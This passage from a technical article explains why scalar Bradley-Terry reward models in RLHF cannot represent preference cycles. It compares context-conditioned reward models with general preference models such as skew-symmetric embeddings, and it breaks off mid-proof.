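# Preference Cycles in Learning from Human Feedback: Conditioning on Context or Modelling Intransitive Preference

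## Preference cycles and why a single reward score cannot represent them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most often language models, on people's judgements of their output. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single number. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In doing so, they assume that one number per response can account for the choices people made.

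A single reward score cannot represent a preference cycle, in which people prefer response A to response B, B to C, and C to A. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Cycles can also involve four or more responses. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet described how majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. A cycle in feedback data may therefore come from mixing judgements that people made for different purposes or by different standards, in which case separating those judgements would remove it. Alternatively, the preferences themselves may be cyclic, in which case an accurate model has to represent the cycle.

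### How comparisons train a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write P(A ≻ B) for the probability that a judge picks A over B, and r(A) for the reward of A. The model sets

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The same statement is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins:

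log( P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A) ) = r(A) − r(B).

Responses with equal reward split the votes evenly. A lead of log 2, about 0.69, gives the better response two votes in three, and a lead of log 4 gives it four in five. (The reward also depends on the prompt, which the formulas here leave out because every comparison is between responses to the same one.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula from a simple model of a judge. Each response has a utility (its reward), the judge perceives each utility with a random error, and the judge picks the response that looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the probability of each choice is given by the formula above. The model therefore allows a judge to pick the worse response sometimes, and more often when the two utilities are close.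 But it can't represent a judge whose standard changes with the pair being compared, because A has the same reward whether it is compared with B or with C.

Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the average of −log P(winner ≻ loser) over those choices. Each probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of rewards fits the data, training settles on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Pairs count in proportion to how often they occur in the data.

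### Three groups and one cycle

Suppose the prompt asks how compound interest works. Response A is the bare formula, B is a plain explanation with a worked example, and C is a full derivation. The judges fall into three equal groups, and each judge always gives the same ranking. Those in a hurry rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. Learners rank them B, C, A. Judges with mathematical training rank them C, A, B, because they want the derivation, would settle for the formula, and find the worked example a waste of time.

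| Group (one third each) | Ranking | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(C ≻ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learners | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained | C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled | none | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last row gives the pooled preference probabilities, which are the chances that one response beats another, averaged over everyone and every circumstance in the data. Two judges in three prefer A to B, two in three prefer B to C, and two in three prefer C to A. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three groups to show that a reward that agreed with the pooled majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is a contradiction.

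The same contradiction arises in any model, not only Bradley-Terry, where the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. Thurstone's older model is one example, and it assumes normally distributed errors where Bradley-Terry assumes Gumbel errors.

The judges in this example disagree more than labellers do in ordinary feedback data, but the example keeps the arithmetic simple. Two judges drawn at random agree about a given pair 5/9 of the time, or 56%. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a rate of about 73% among the labellers of one instruction-following project, after a screening that favoured labellers who agreed with the researchers.

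### Transitivity for probabilities, and the cycle sum

Judges disagree and make mistakes, so transitivity in their preferences has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity is the least demanding definition in common use. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. As Toyoda notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), this condition holds exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every pairwise majority.

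If A is usually preferred to B and B to C, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains this condition using positions on a line. If B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C is at least as long as either step, so the preference between A and C should be at least as clear as the other two. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that every model built on differences of scores implies the strong condition.

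Bradley-Terry is stricter than both the weak and strong conditions. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out that, under Bradley-Terry, any two of the probabilities in a triple determine the third. In the example, A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 2/3. The weak condition then requires A to beat C with probability at least 1/2, and the strong condition requires at least 2/3. Bradley-Terry requires exactly 4/5, because the two score differences of log 2 add up to log 4. The pooled probability is 1/3, which violates all three requirements.

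A single number measures the misfit. The cycle sum is the total of the log-odds around the circle, first A over B, then B over C, then C over A. For any scalar reward under Bradley-Terry it vanishes, since every reward enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

In the example, each link has odds of two to one and contributes log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) get the same figure from the same probabilities in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. An older version of the condition, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits to Luce and Suppes, multiplies instead of adding. If each pair gets one independent vote, the three votes must be as likely to form the circle A over B, B over C, C over A as to form the reverse circle. Here the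 chances are 8/27 and 1/27, and the logarithm of their ratio is again 3 log 2.

The converse also holds. Suppose that chains of comparisons connect all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses, then there is a Bradley-Terry reward, unique up to an added constant, that reproduces the data exactly. To construct it, one can set r(A) to zero and find the reward of every other response by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from A. Any two chains to the same response give the same total because the log-odds sum to zero around the loop they form.

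Every preference cycle has a nonzero cycle sum, because all its log-odds have the same sign, but a nonzero sum can also occur without a preference cycle. Suppose A beat C with probability 0.7 instead of the 1/3 above. The majorities would then give the ranking A, B, C, and even the strong condition would hold. The cycle sum would still be about 0.54, because under Bradley-Terry that probability would have to be 0.8.

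Xing explains nonzero sums without assuming that judges disagree about values. In this explanation, judges share one underlying ranking but notice some differences more readily than others, which stretches some log-odds and shrinks others. In Xing's three-item example, judges are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to that between A and C. Every majority favours the better item, but the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranks B above A. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two language models, Xing finds a cyclic component in the log-odds that is larger than sampling noise would produce. This is evidence against any exact scalar score for the models, but it does not by itself show that majority preferences among them form a cycle.

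A cycle formed by single votes is even weaker evidence that preferences are cyclic. If all judges were indifferent and flipped a coin for each pair, three votes on three responses would form a cycle one time in four. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that preferences are transitive. Toyoda observes that the usual statistical tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it only means that the evidence against it is weak.

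### What training does with a cycle

Suppose the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair in the example. At the minimum of the training loss, the wins that the model predicts for each response, totalled over its opponents, must equal the wins that the response actually has. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, for a total of 1. B and C have the same total. Equal rewards predict 1/2 against each opponent, which also makes 1, and because the loss is convex there is no other solution apart from adding a constant. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 1/2 for every pair. (The totals are what voting theorists call Borda scores.)

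The fit would look the same if every judge were indifferent among the three responses, but no judge in the example is. The difference is hard to detect from the loss, which averages about 0.693 per comparison for the fitted model and would average about 0.637 for a model that predicted the pooled probabilities.

The outcome changes if some comparisons are missing. Without any comparisons of C with A, Bradley-Terry fits the remaining data perfectly, with rewards of log 4 for A, log 2 for B and 0 for C. It then predicts that A beats C four times in five, although two judges in three prefer C. If the comparisons of A with B were missing instead, B would rank first. The ranking that a reward model learns from a population with cyclic preferences can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected. A data set can show a cycle on a single prompt only if it has at least three responses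 to that prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of giving its labellers between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A labeller who puts all the responses in one order still cannot produce a cycle, so a cycle can appear only if several people judge the same prompt or people judge the pairs one by one.

A larger network does not help either. Reward models typically turn the prompt and response into a list of features and compute the score from those. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of such a model into two parts. One is the information lost when the features fail to distinguish different responses. The other, agreement cost, is the loss that no scalar reward could avoid given the features. Finer features reduce the first part, but they also separate responses that the model had treated as identical, which can expose cycles.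 In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The underlying theorem gives lower bounds on the two parts but does not determine the best number of features for a given data set. The same analysis covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula.

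### Aggregate cycles and within-context cycles

Each row above the pooled row in the table describes a transitive group. The hurried judges prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, and the other two groups are just as consistent with their own orders. The cycle appears only when the groups are averaged, so it is an aggregate cycle, meaning a cycle in pooled preference probabilities. Such a cycle can arise even if every judge is transitive. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) presents the same three rankings as matrices of winning margins. Two of the three raters outvote the third on each comparison, so averaging the matrices leaves a margin of one third at every step of the cycle.

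The cycle can also appear when the judges are less rigid than in the table. If each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with the same reward gap between first and second place as between second and third, every link of the pooled cycle has a probability of about 0.53 when the gap is 1 and about 0.64 when it is 3. This probability stays above 1/2 for any positive gap and approaches 2/3 as the gap grows. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore describe every person in a population exactly and still fail for the population as a whole. This happens because pooling averages the probabilities, which are a nonlinear (logistic) function of the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds themselves would keep their sum around the cycle at zero, as it is within each group.

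A within-context cycle is one that remains when the judge, the criterion and the circumstances stay fixed. The criterion must be fixed as well as the judge, because one person may compare A with B for accuracy and B with C for tone. If identical judges applied one criterion throughout and still picked A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three, their votes would produce exactly the pooled row of the table. The two populations would then look the same unless someone had recorded who cast each vote. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues: pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator in a mixed population, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

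The obvious remedy for the three groups is to give the reward model the judge's group as an additional input. It can then learn a separate scalar reward for each group, and no cycle remains. The alternative is to keep the pooled cycle and use a model or training objective that can handle it. For the population of identical judges, only this alternative would reproduce the votes, because the group label would be useless. It is seldom clear which kind of population produced real data, and researchers have favoured different approaches.

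Those who favour conditioning on context take a cycle as a sign of hidden context, an unrecorded variable that affected the judgements, and use a scalar reward within each value of that variable. Okahara and colleagues say that explanations of this general kind, based on mixed orders or attributes of the match-up, are common in the statistical literature on intransitive comparisons. Those who favour a general preference model give up the scalar reward and predict the probability for each pair from both responses together, so the model can assign a probability of 2/3 to each of the three links in the cycle. Others train instead for a Nash policy, a possibly randomised way of responding that no other policy beats more than half the time.

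## The case for conditioning on context

Conditioning on context keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and gives the reward one more input. Write u(z, y) for the utility of response y in context z, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The conditional Bradley-Terry model sets

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | z) = σ(u(z, y₁) − u(z, y₂)).

Within any single context, a context-conditioned model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item one score, so a cycle can appear only when contexts are pooled. Statisticians use the same construction. For instance, *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) defines a contextual Bradley-Terry-Luce model in which each item's score is a function of a context vector.

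The context can be anything that changes which response people prefer, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. For example, HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI developer Anthropic, mixes comparisons where annotators looked for the more helpful answer with others where they looked for the more harmless one. The context can also be the user's goal, since the same essay request may be for a nutrition class or a business competition. It can also be a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer gives a language model before the conversation.

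### Judgements that hold only in some circumstances

The philosophical case for this model rests on a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to feedback data and argues that many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor. Annotators who lack this information must guess it, and they guess differently. Agreement between annotators can be as low as about 65%.

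On this view, an aggregate cycle can arise without a contradiction in anyone's values. A person can consistently hold that A is better than B for someone in a hurry and that C is better than A for a mathematician. The conflict arises only because the data don't record whom each comparison is for.

The earlier example with three groups of judges shows how much those words can matter. Suppose again that each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with utility 2 for its favourite response, 1 for the next and 0 for the last.

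| Group (one third each) | u(A), u(B), u(C) | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(C ≻ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Learners | 0, 2, 1 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Trained | 1, 0, 2 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| Pooled | none | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |

Each group's log-odds are 1, 1 and −2 in some order, so they sum to zero. The pooled log-odds are about 0.11 on every link and sum to about 0.33. Conditioning on the group label removes the cycle and also improves prediction far more than modelling the cycle would. The lowest training loss a single reward can reach is 0.693 per comparison, and a model that reproduced the pooled cycle perfectly would lower it only to about 0.692. A model given the group label would reach about 0.510, because the near-indifference in the pooled data comes from averaging fairly strong preferences that point in different directions.

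### What a single reward measures when context is hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context broadly, to include the annotator's identity, the criterion they apply, the day of the week and momentary errors of perception. The paper proves that a single Bradley-Terry reward trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average probability of beating the alternatives in the data.

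Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the minimum of the training loss, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, as in the fit to the three groups. Against a given set of opponents, a response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward. The argument assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation follows the same ranking.

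Borda count can disagree with expected utility, which is the average of u(z, y) over contexts. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths. A third of users have utility 4 for a long summary, 1 for a medium one and 0 for a short one. Another third have utility 4 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long. The rest have utility 1 for medium and 0 for the other two. Expected utility is 4/3 for both short and long, and 1 for medium. If each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, medium beats each of the others with probability 0.503, while short and long each beat the other half the time. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count, and a pooled reward model would rank it first.

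The discrepancy comes from the logistic function. A utility gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%, so tripling the gap less than doubles the margin over 50%. Intense preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose that mentioning a grant for low-income students lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80% of users with high incomes and raises it by ten units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units per user on average, but the majority prefers responses that leave it out, and the trained reward is higher for those responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could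 also be dangerous, so expected utility is not automatically the right target.

The two rankings agree when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response's utility. Otherwise, no algorithm can reliably recover the expected-utility ranking from pooled comparisons, no matter how many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who always choose the response with the higher utility, and Shirali and colleagues for any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. The table above shows a mild case, in which a pooled majority prefers A to B although their average utilities are equal.

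Even without a preference cycle, the Borda ranking can depend on which alternatives the developers include. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions and the top choice for 136.

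### Detecting context without knowing what it is

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a first remedy. The reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y), and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is the chance that a draw from the first curve exceeds an independent draw from the second:

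P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Φ( (μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)) / √(s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed grid of utility values. In both, the spread represents variation across hidden contexts, so it does not vanish as the data grow.

The spread can be used to measure how much context is missing. The measure is r², the share of the variance in utility that the responses themselves account for, and hidden context accounts for the rest. The bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 on the harmlessness half. On the two halves combined, r² fell to 0.53, even though the model had no labels for which criterion applied.

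The spread can also be used to score answers more cautiously. Jailbreak prompts trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The grid version reduced this to 13% when each answer was scored by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on harmless prompts was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The reduction came from the cautious scoring, since the same model favoured the harmful answer for 32% of the jailbreak prompts when answers were scored by their averages.

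Choices alone do not fix the size of the spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out. Its remedy is extra information about how likely each response is to exceed each of two utility thresholds. (The value of r² survives the rescaling, because the multiplier cancels.)

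Distributional models have a more basic limitation with preference cycles, because the distributions show how often a response has each utility but not which group assigns it. In the three-group example, every response has utility 2 in one group, 1 in another and 0 in the third. The three distributions are therefore identical, and independent draws from them give a predicted preference probability of 1/2 for every pair. The bell-curve version cannot represent any cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Pitis and colleagues object that a distributional model leaves the context implicit and so cannot settle a comparison whose answer depends on it. They propose stating or inferring the context.

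### Prediction error and inference error

Pitis and colleagues support this proposal with a bound on the error of a reward model. In their formalism, a user has an intent i and a scalar utility u(i, y) for each response. The user writes a prompt x, which specifies the intent only in part. An annotator reads the prompt, infers an intent, and chooses between two responses according to Bradley-Terry with that intent's utilities. A context z is additional information that narrows down the possible intents. The utility of a response given the prompt alone is an expected utility:

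u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) u((x, z), y), summing over contexts z.

Now compare two responses. Let Δ(z) be the difference between their utilities in context z, and let Δ be the average of Δ(z) with weights p(z), leaving out the prompt to shorten the notation. A reward model has its own estimates of the differences, Δ̂(z), and of the weights, p̂(z), which give it an overall estimate Δ̂. Its error is

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) Δ(z) − Σ p̂(z) Δ̂(z).

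Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂(z) splits this into two sums:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)) + Σ Δ̂(z) (p(z) − p̂(z)).

Since the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms,

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the context-specific prediction error, the average error the model would make if given the context. The second is the context-inference error, which weights mistakes about the context by how strongly each context favours one response under the model.

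In the three-group example, the differences for A against B are 1 for hurried judges, −2 for learners and 1 for trained judges, so the average is 0. A model that has all three differences right has zero prediction error. If its estimated user shares are one half for hurried judges and one quarter for each of the other groups, it estimates an average difference of 0.25. The bound allows for an error of up to 0.42.

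A simpler version of the bound applies when each user has one definite context and the model guesses one. If the differences are accurate, mistaking a hurried user for a trained one causes no error in comparing A with B, because the difference is 1 for both. Mistaking the hurried user for a learner produces an error of 3 and reverses the preference. The model therefore needs to infer the right context only when the difference between the responses being compared varies by context.

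If a reward model predicts well once it has the context, most of the remaining problem is finding the context. Pitis and colleagues suggest that developers could then spend some of their annotation budget on descriptions of context instead of more rankings of responses to ambiguous prompts. They conjecture that this would need less data, because there should be fewer relevant contexts than possible responses. This approach depends on whether models use a stated context, and in their experiments models usually benefited from one but sometimes failed to use it. The bound also doesn't show that conditioning will remove a cycle from real data, because the formalism gives every intent a scalar utility and so rules out within-context cycles by assumption. A context detailed enough to name the preferred response would also make the first sum zero without making the problem any easier.

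### Choosing how to combine the contexts

A pooled reward model combines contexts by Borda count, whether or not its developers intended it. If developers model a separate utility for each context, they can choose the rule, including Borda count. One alternative is expected utility, which can never produce a cycle because it amounts to averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. Another is jury learning, in which developers choose the groups on a simulated jury and their proportions, then combine the jurors' predicted judgements.

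If choices between responses are the only evidence about utilities, a developer is not entirely free to decide how to combine the groups' utilities. Adding 10 to all of one group's utilities changes none of its choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off, so a rule that maximises the worst-off group's utility could give different answers for the same data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities (plus a constant) avoid this problem. They regard the average over users as the natural case, because any other weighting treats people unequally and would need a justification. To protect the worst-off group, a developer would have to fix a common zero point for the groups by some other means.

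Shirali and colleagues also give a practical reason to learn each user type's utilities separately. Suppose a developer has a choice from every type on every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that all types choose y₂ rather than all choosing y₁ equal the sum of their utility differences, so unanimous choices reveal which response has the higher average utility. They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the policy with the highest average utility must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Learning a reward for each type and then averaging the rewards makes use of these pairs, but requires training and storing more models.

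A conditional model can sometimes avoid averaging by serving each user according to that user's context. In the three-group example, any single response has an average utility of 1 across the population, while giving each group its favourite yields 2 for everyone. A developer can steer a conditional model by changing the stated context. Conditioning also makes the assumption behind an answer visible. If a college-admissions chatbot mentions the grant only to users it infers are from low-income families, someone can check that inference. Still, Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference, and it may be the only option if users' types are unknown.

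### Inferring a context that nobody recorded

Most feedback data do not record the contexts behind the choices, and anonymous choices cannot show whether people differ in lasting ways. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a pair of responses on which the votes split evenly. The annotators may belong to two camps that always disagree, they may all be choosing at random, or they may all consider the responses tied and pick one only because the form requires it. All three populations produce the same data. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals how often they have no strict preference, and asking the same annotator twice reveals lasting disagreement.

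The second measure is the rate at which two different annotators disagree about a pair, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that, with the two options scored as +1 and −1, this difference is half the variance in average choice between types of annotator. For A against B in the table above, two different judges disagree 50% of the time, while a judge asked twice gives conflicting answers only 33% of the time. If all judges were identical and chose A with probability 0.527, both rates would be 50%. The method assumes that people do not remember and repeat their first answer, and it treats any context that changes between occasions, such as a judge's mood, as noise. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data.

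Mixture models try to find the groups without such repeats. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several reward functions at once and treat each choice as coming from one of them:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ wₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)), summing over components k.

The weights wₖ(x) depend on the prompt, so different components can dominate on different kinds of question. A penalty discourages the model from relying on one component throughout. A second stage uses a small set of comparisons with explicit context, such as a user's instructions. For each comparison, the method raises the weights of the components that predicted the choice well and lowers the others. It then trains a router, a small network that predicts the new weights from the prompt and the context.

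A mixture of three equally weighted components can reproduce the pooled row of the table exactly, but so can many other mixtures. Each component has two free utility differences and the weights add two more unknowns, so there are eight unknowns and only three observed probabilities. Structure shared across prompts may narrow the possibilities, but the components need not correspond to real groups of people. Recording which annotator made each choice helps more. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, whereas two per annotator can identify the distribution of types under mild structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between estimating which type produced each choice and retraining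 a policy for each type.

Other methods place each user at a point in a continuous space instead of in a group. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), an encoder network turns several choices by one person into a distribution over a vector z, and both the reward model and the language model take z as an input. A new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder estimates their z, and the language model uses it to respond. The only addition to standard RLHF training data is a set of comparisons linked to the same annotator. However, the encoder can fail by giving everyone nearly the same z. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases of this failure, known as posterior collapse, in which the vectors no longer distinguish types of user and the conditional model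 reduces to a pooled one.

More recent work infers the context from examples supplied when the reward model is used. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a Bradley-Terry reward and studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the examples illustrate one criterion rather than one person's preferences, and the model estimates both the probability that one response beats another under that criterion and its uncertainty about that probability. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends gathering examples by asking questions that quickly identify a user's preferences.

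An inferred context can also be a written description. Pitis and colleagues had a language model write a profile of each simulated user from that user's past choices, and 32 choices were enough to recover most of the benefit of the true profile. Unlike a vector, a written profile can be read and corrected by the user. But one profile has to cover every prompt, and the same user may want a full derivation in mathematics but only a short answer in law.

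## The case for a preference model that can represent cycles

Conditioning on context works only if someone has recorded the right context or a model can infer it. A general preference model needs neither, because it directly predicts the preference probability for each pair and can reproduce a cycle whatever its cause.

### Models that take both responses as input

The most direct design gives a language model the prompt and both responses, and trains it to predict which response people preferred. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. PairRM, by Jiang and colleagues, joins the prompt and the two responses into one text and adds a small classifier at the end. Munos and colleagues asked a model which of two summaries was better, and took the preference from the score it gave to one chosen answer token.

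Such a pair model can express any cycle, because its output for A and B does not restrict its output for B and C. Its drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the model, which is 10 runs for 5 responses and 4,950 for 100, while a reward model needs only one run per response. The difference matters most when a system has to choose among many candidate answers it has generated for a problem.

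Pair models are also sensitive to the order of the responses. Most language models process each word with only the earlier words as context, so the first response affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Swapping the responses can therefore change the prediction, and the predicted values of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) may not add up to 1. Developers shuffle the order in the training data to reduce this effect, but Zhang and colleagues say the outputs remain highly asymmetric.

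An order effect can create a false cycle. If a model favours whichever response comes first, comparing A with B, B with C, and C with A in those orders produces a cycle of predictions, even if the three responses are identical. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the asymmetry but doubles the number of model runs.

### How the General Preference Model works

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. Like a reward model, it runs the language model on each response separately, but it outputs an embedding (a vector of numbers) instead of a single reward. A fixed formula then combines the embeddings of responses A and B into a score s(A ≻ B), which represents the log-odds that A beats B. The logistic function turns this score into a probability.

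In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, g and h, which make its embedding an arrow in a plane. The score is

s(A ≻ B) = g(A) h(B) − h(A) g(B).

Swapping A and B flips the sign of the score, so this is a skew-symmetric embedding. The two predicted probabilities always add up to 1, and any response scores 0 against itself. Zhang and colleagues write the same formula with a matrix, the skew-symmetric operator, which rotates A's vector by 90 degrees, from (g, h) to (−h, g). The score is the inner product of the rotated vector and B's vector.

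Geometrically, the score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats every response whose vector lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from its own.

Larger versions use 2k numbers to place each response in k separate planes, then add the scores from all the planes. The operator stays fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that any skew-symmetric operator that preserves vector lengths performs the same quarter turns in some rotated set of coordinates. The network can learn the rotation, so fixing the operator does not reduce the range of preferences the model can represent.

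The full model has two more parts. It rescales every embedding to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded and the training stable. It also has a scale gate, a component that takes the prompt x and outputs a weight λₗ(x), zero or positive, for each plane l. The score becomes

s(A ≻ B | x) = Σ λₗ(x) (gₗ(A) hₗ(B) − hₗ(A) gₗ(B)), summing over planes l.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may come to represent different aspects of a response, such as helpfulness or creativity, and that the gate adjusts their importance based on the prompt. But the training data only record which response won, so a plane need not match any aspect a person could name.

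Zhang and colleagues train the model with the same kind of loss as a reward model, but divide the score by a constant, 0.1 in their experiments, before applying the logistic function. Some rescaling is necessary because, with vectors of length 1 and no gate or constant, no score could exceed 1 and the model could never predict a probability above 0.73.

Scoring K responses takes K runs of the language model, as with a reward model. Comparing all K(K − 1)/2 pairs then takes only a few multiplications per pair. Finding each response's average score against a batch takes even less computation, because the formula is linear in each vector and the average therefore equals the response's score against the batch's average vector.

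The formula is older than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalisation of expected-utility theory that allows intransitive preferences.

### Cycles and rankings in one plane

A single plane is enough to represent a cycle of three responses. Let the vectors of A, B and C have length 1 and point in the directions 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A is then a turn of 120 degrees anticlockwise, so every link has a score of sin 120°, about 0.866, and a probability of about 0.704. A gate value of 0.80 would lower each score to log 2 and each probability to 2/3, which matches the pooled votes of the three groups of judges exactly.

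The Bradley-Terry model is another arrangement in the same plane. If every response has h = 1 and its reward as g, the score becomes

s(A ≻ B) = r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B) = r(A) − r(B).

All the arrows then end on one horizontal line and point into the upper half of the plane. They can therefore be ordered from most clockwise to most anticlockwise, and each response beats every response after it, so there can be no cycle.

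Vectors in a half-plane always produce a ranking, but their scores do not always satisfy Bradley-Terry. With unit vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the first response beats the second by 0.64 and the second beats the third by 0.64. Bradley-Terry would require the first to beat the third by 1.29, but the score is 0.98. The cycle sum is therefore about 0.30, even though the preferences are transitive.

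### What the embeddings can represent

With enough planes, GPM can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for n responses, n planes are enough to reproduce any pairwise scores that satisfy s(B ≻ A) = −s(A ≻ B).

The proof constructs the vectors directly. Give each response a plane of its own, where its coordinates are (1, 0). In the plane that belongs to another response X, give A the coordinates (0, ½ s(X ≻ A)). The score of A against B then has contributions from only two planes:

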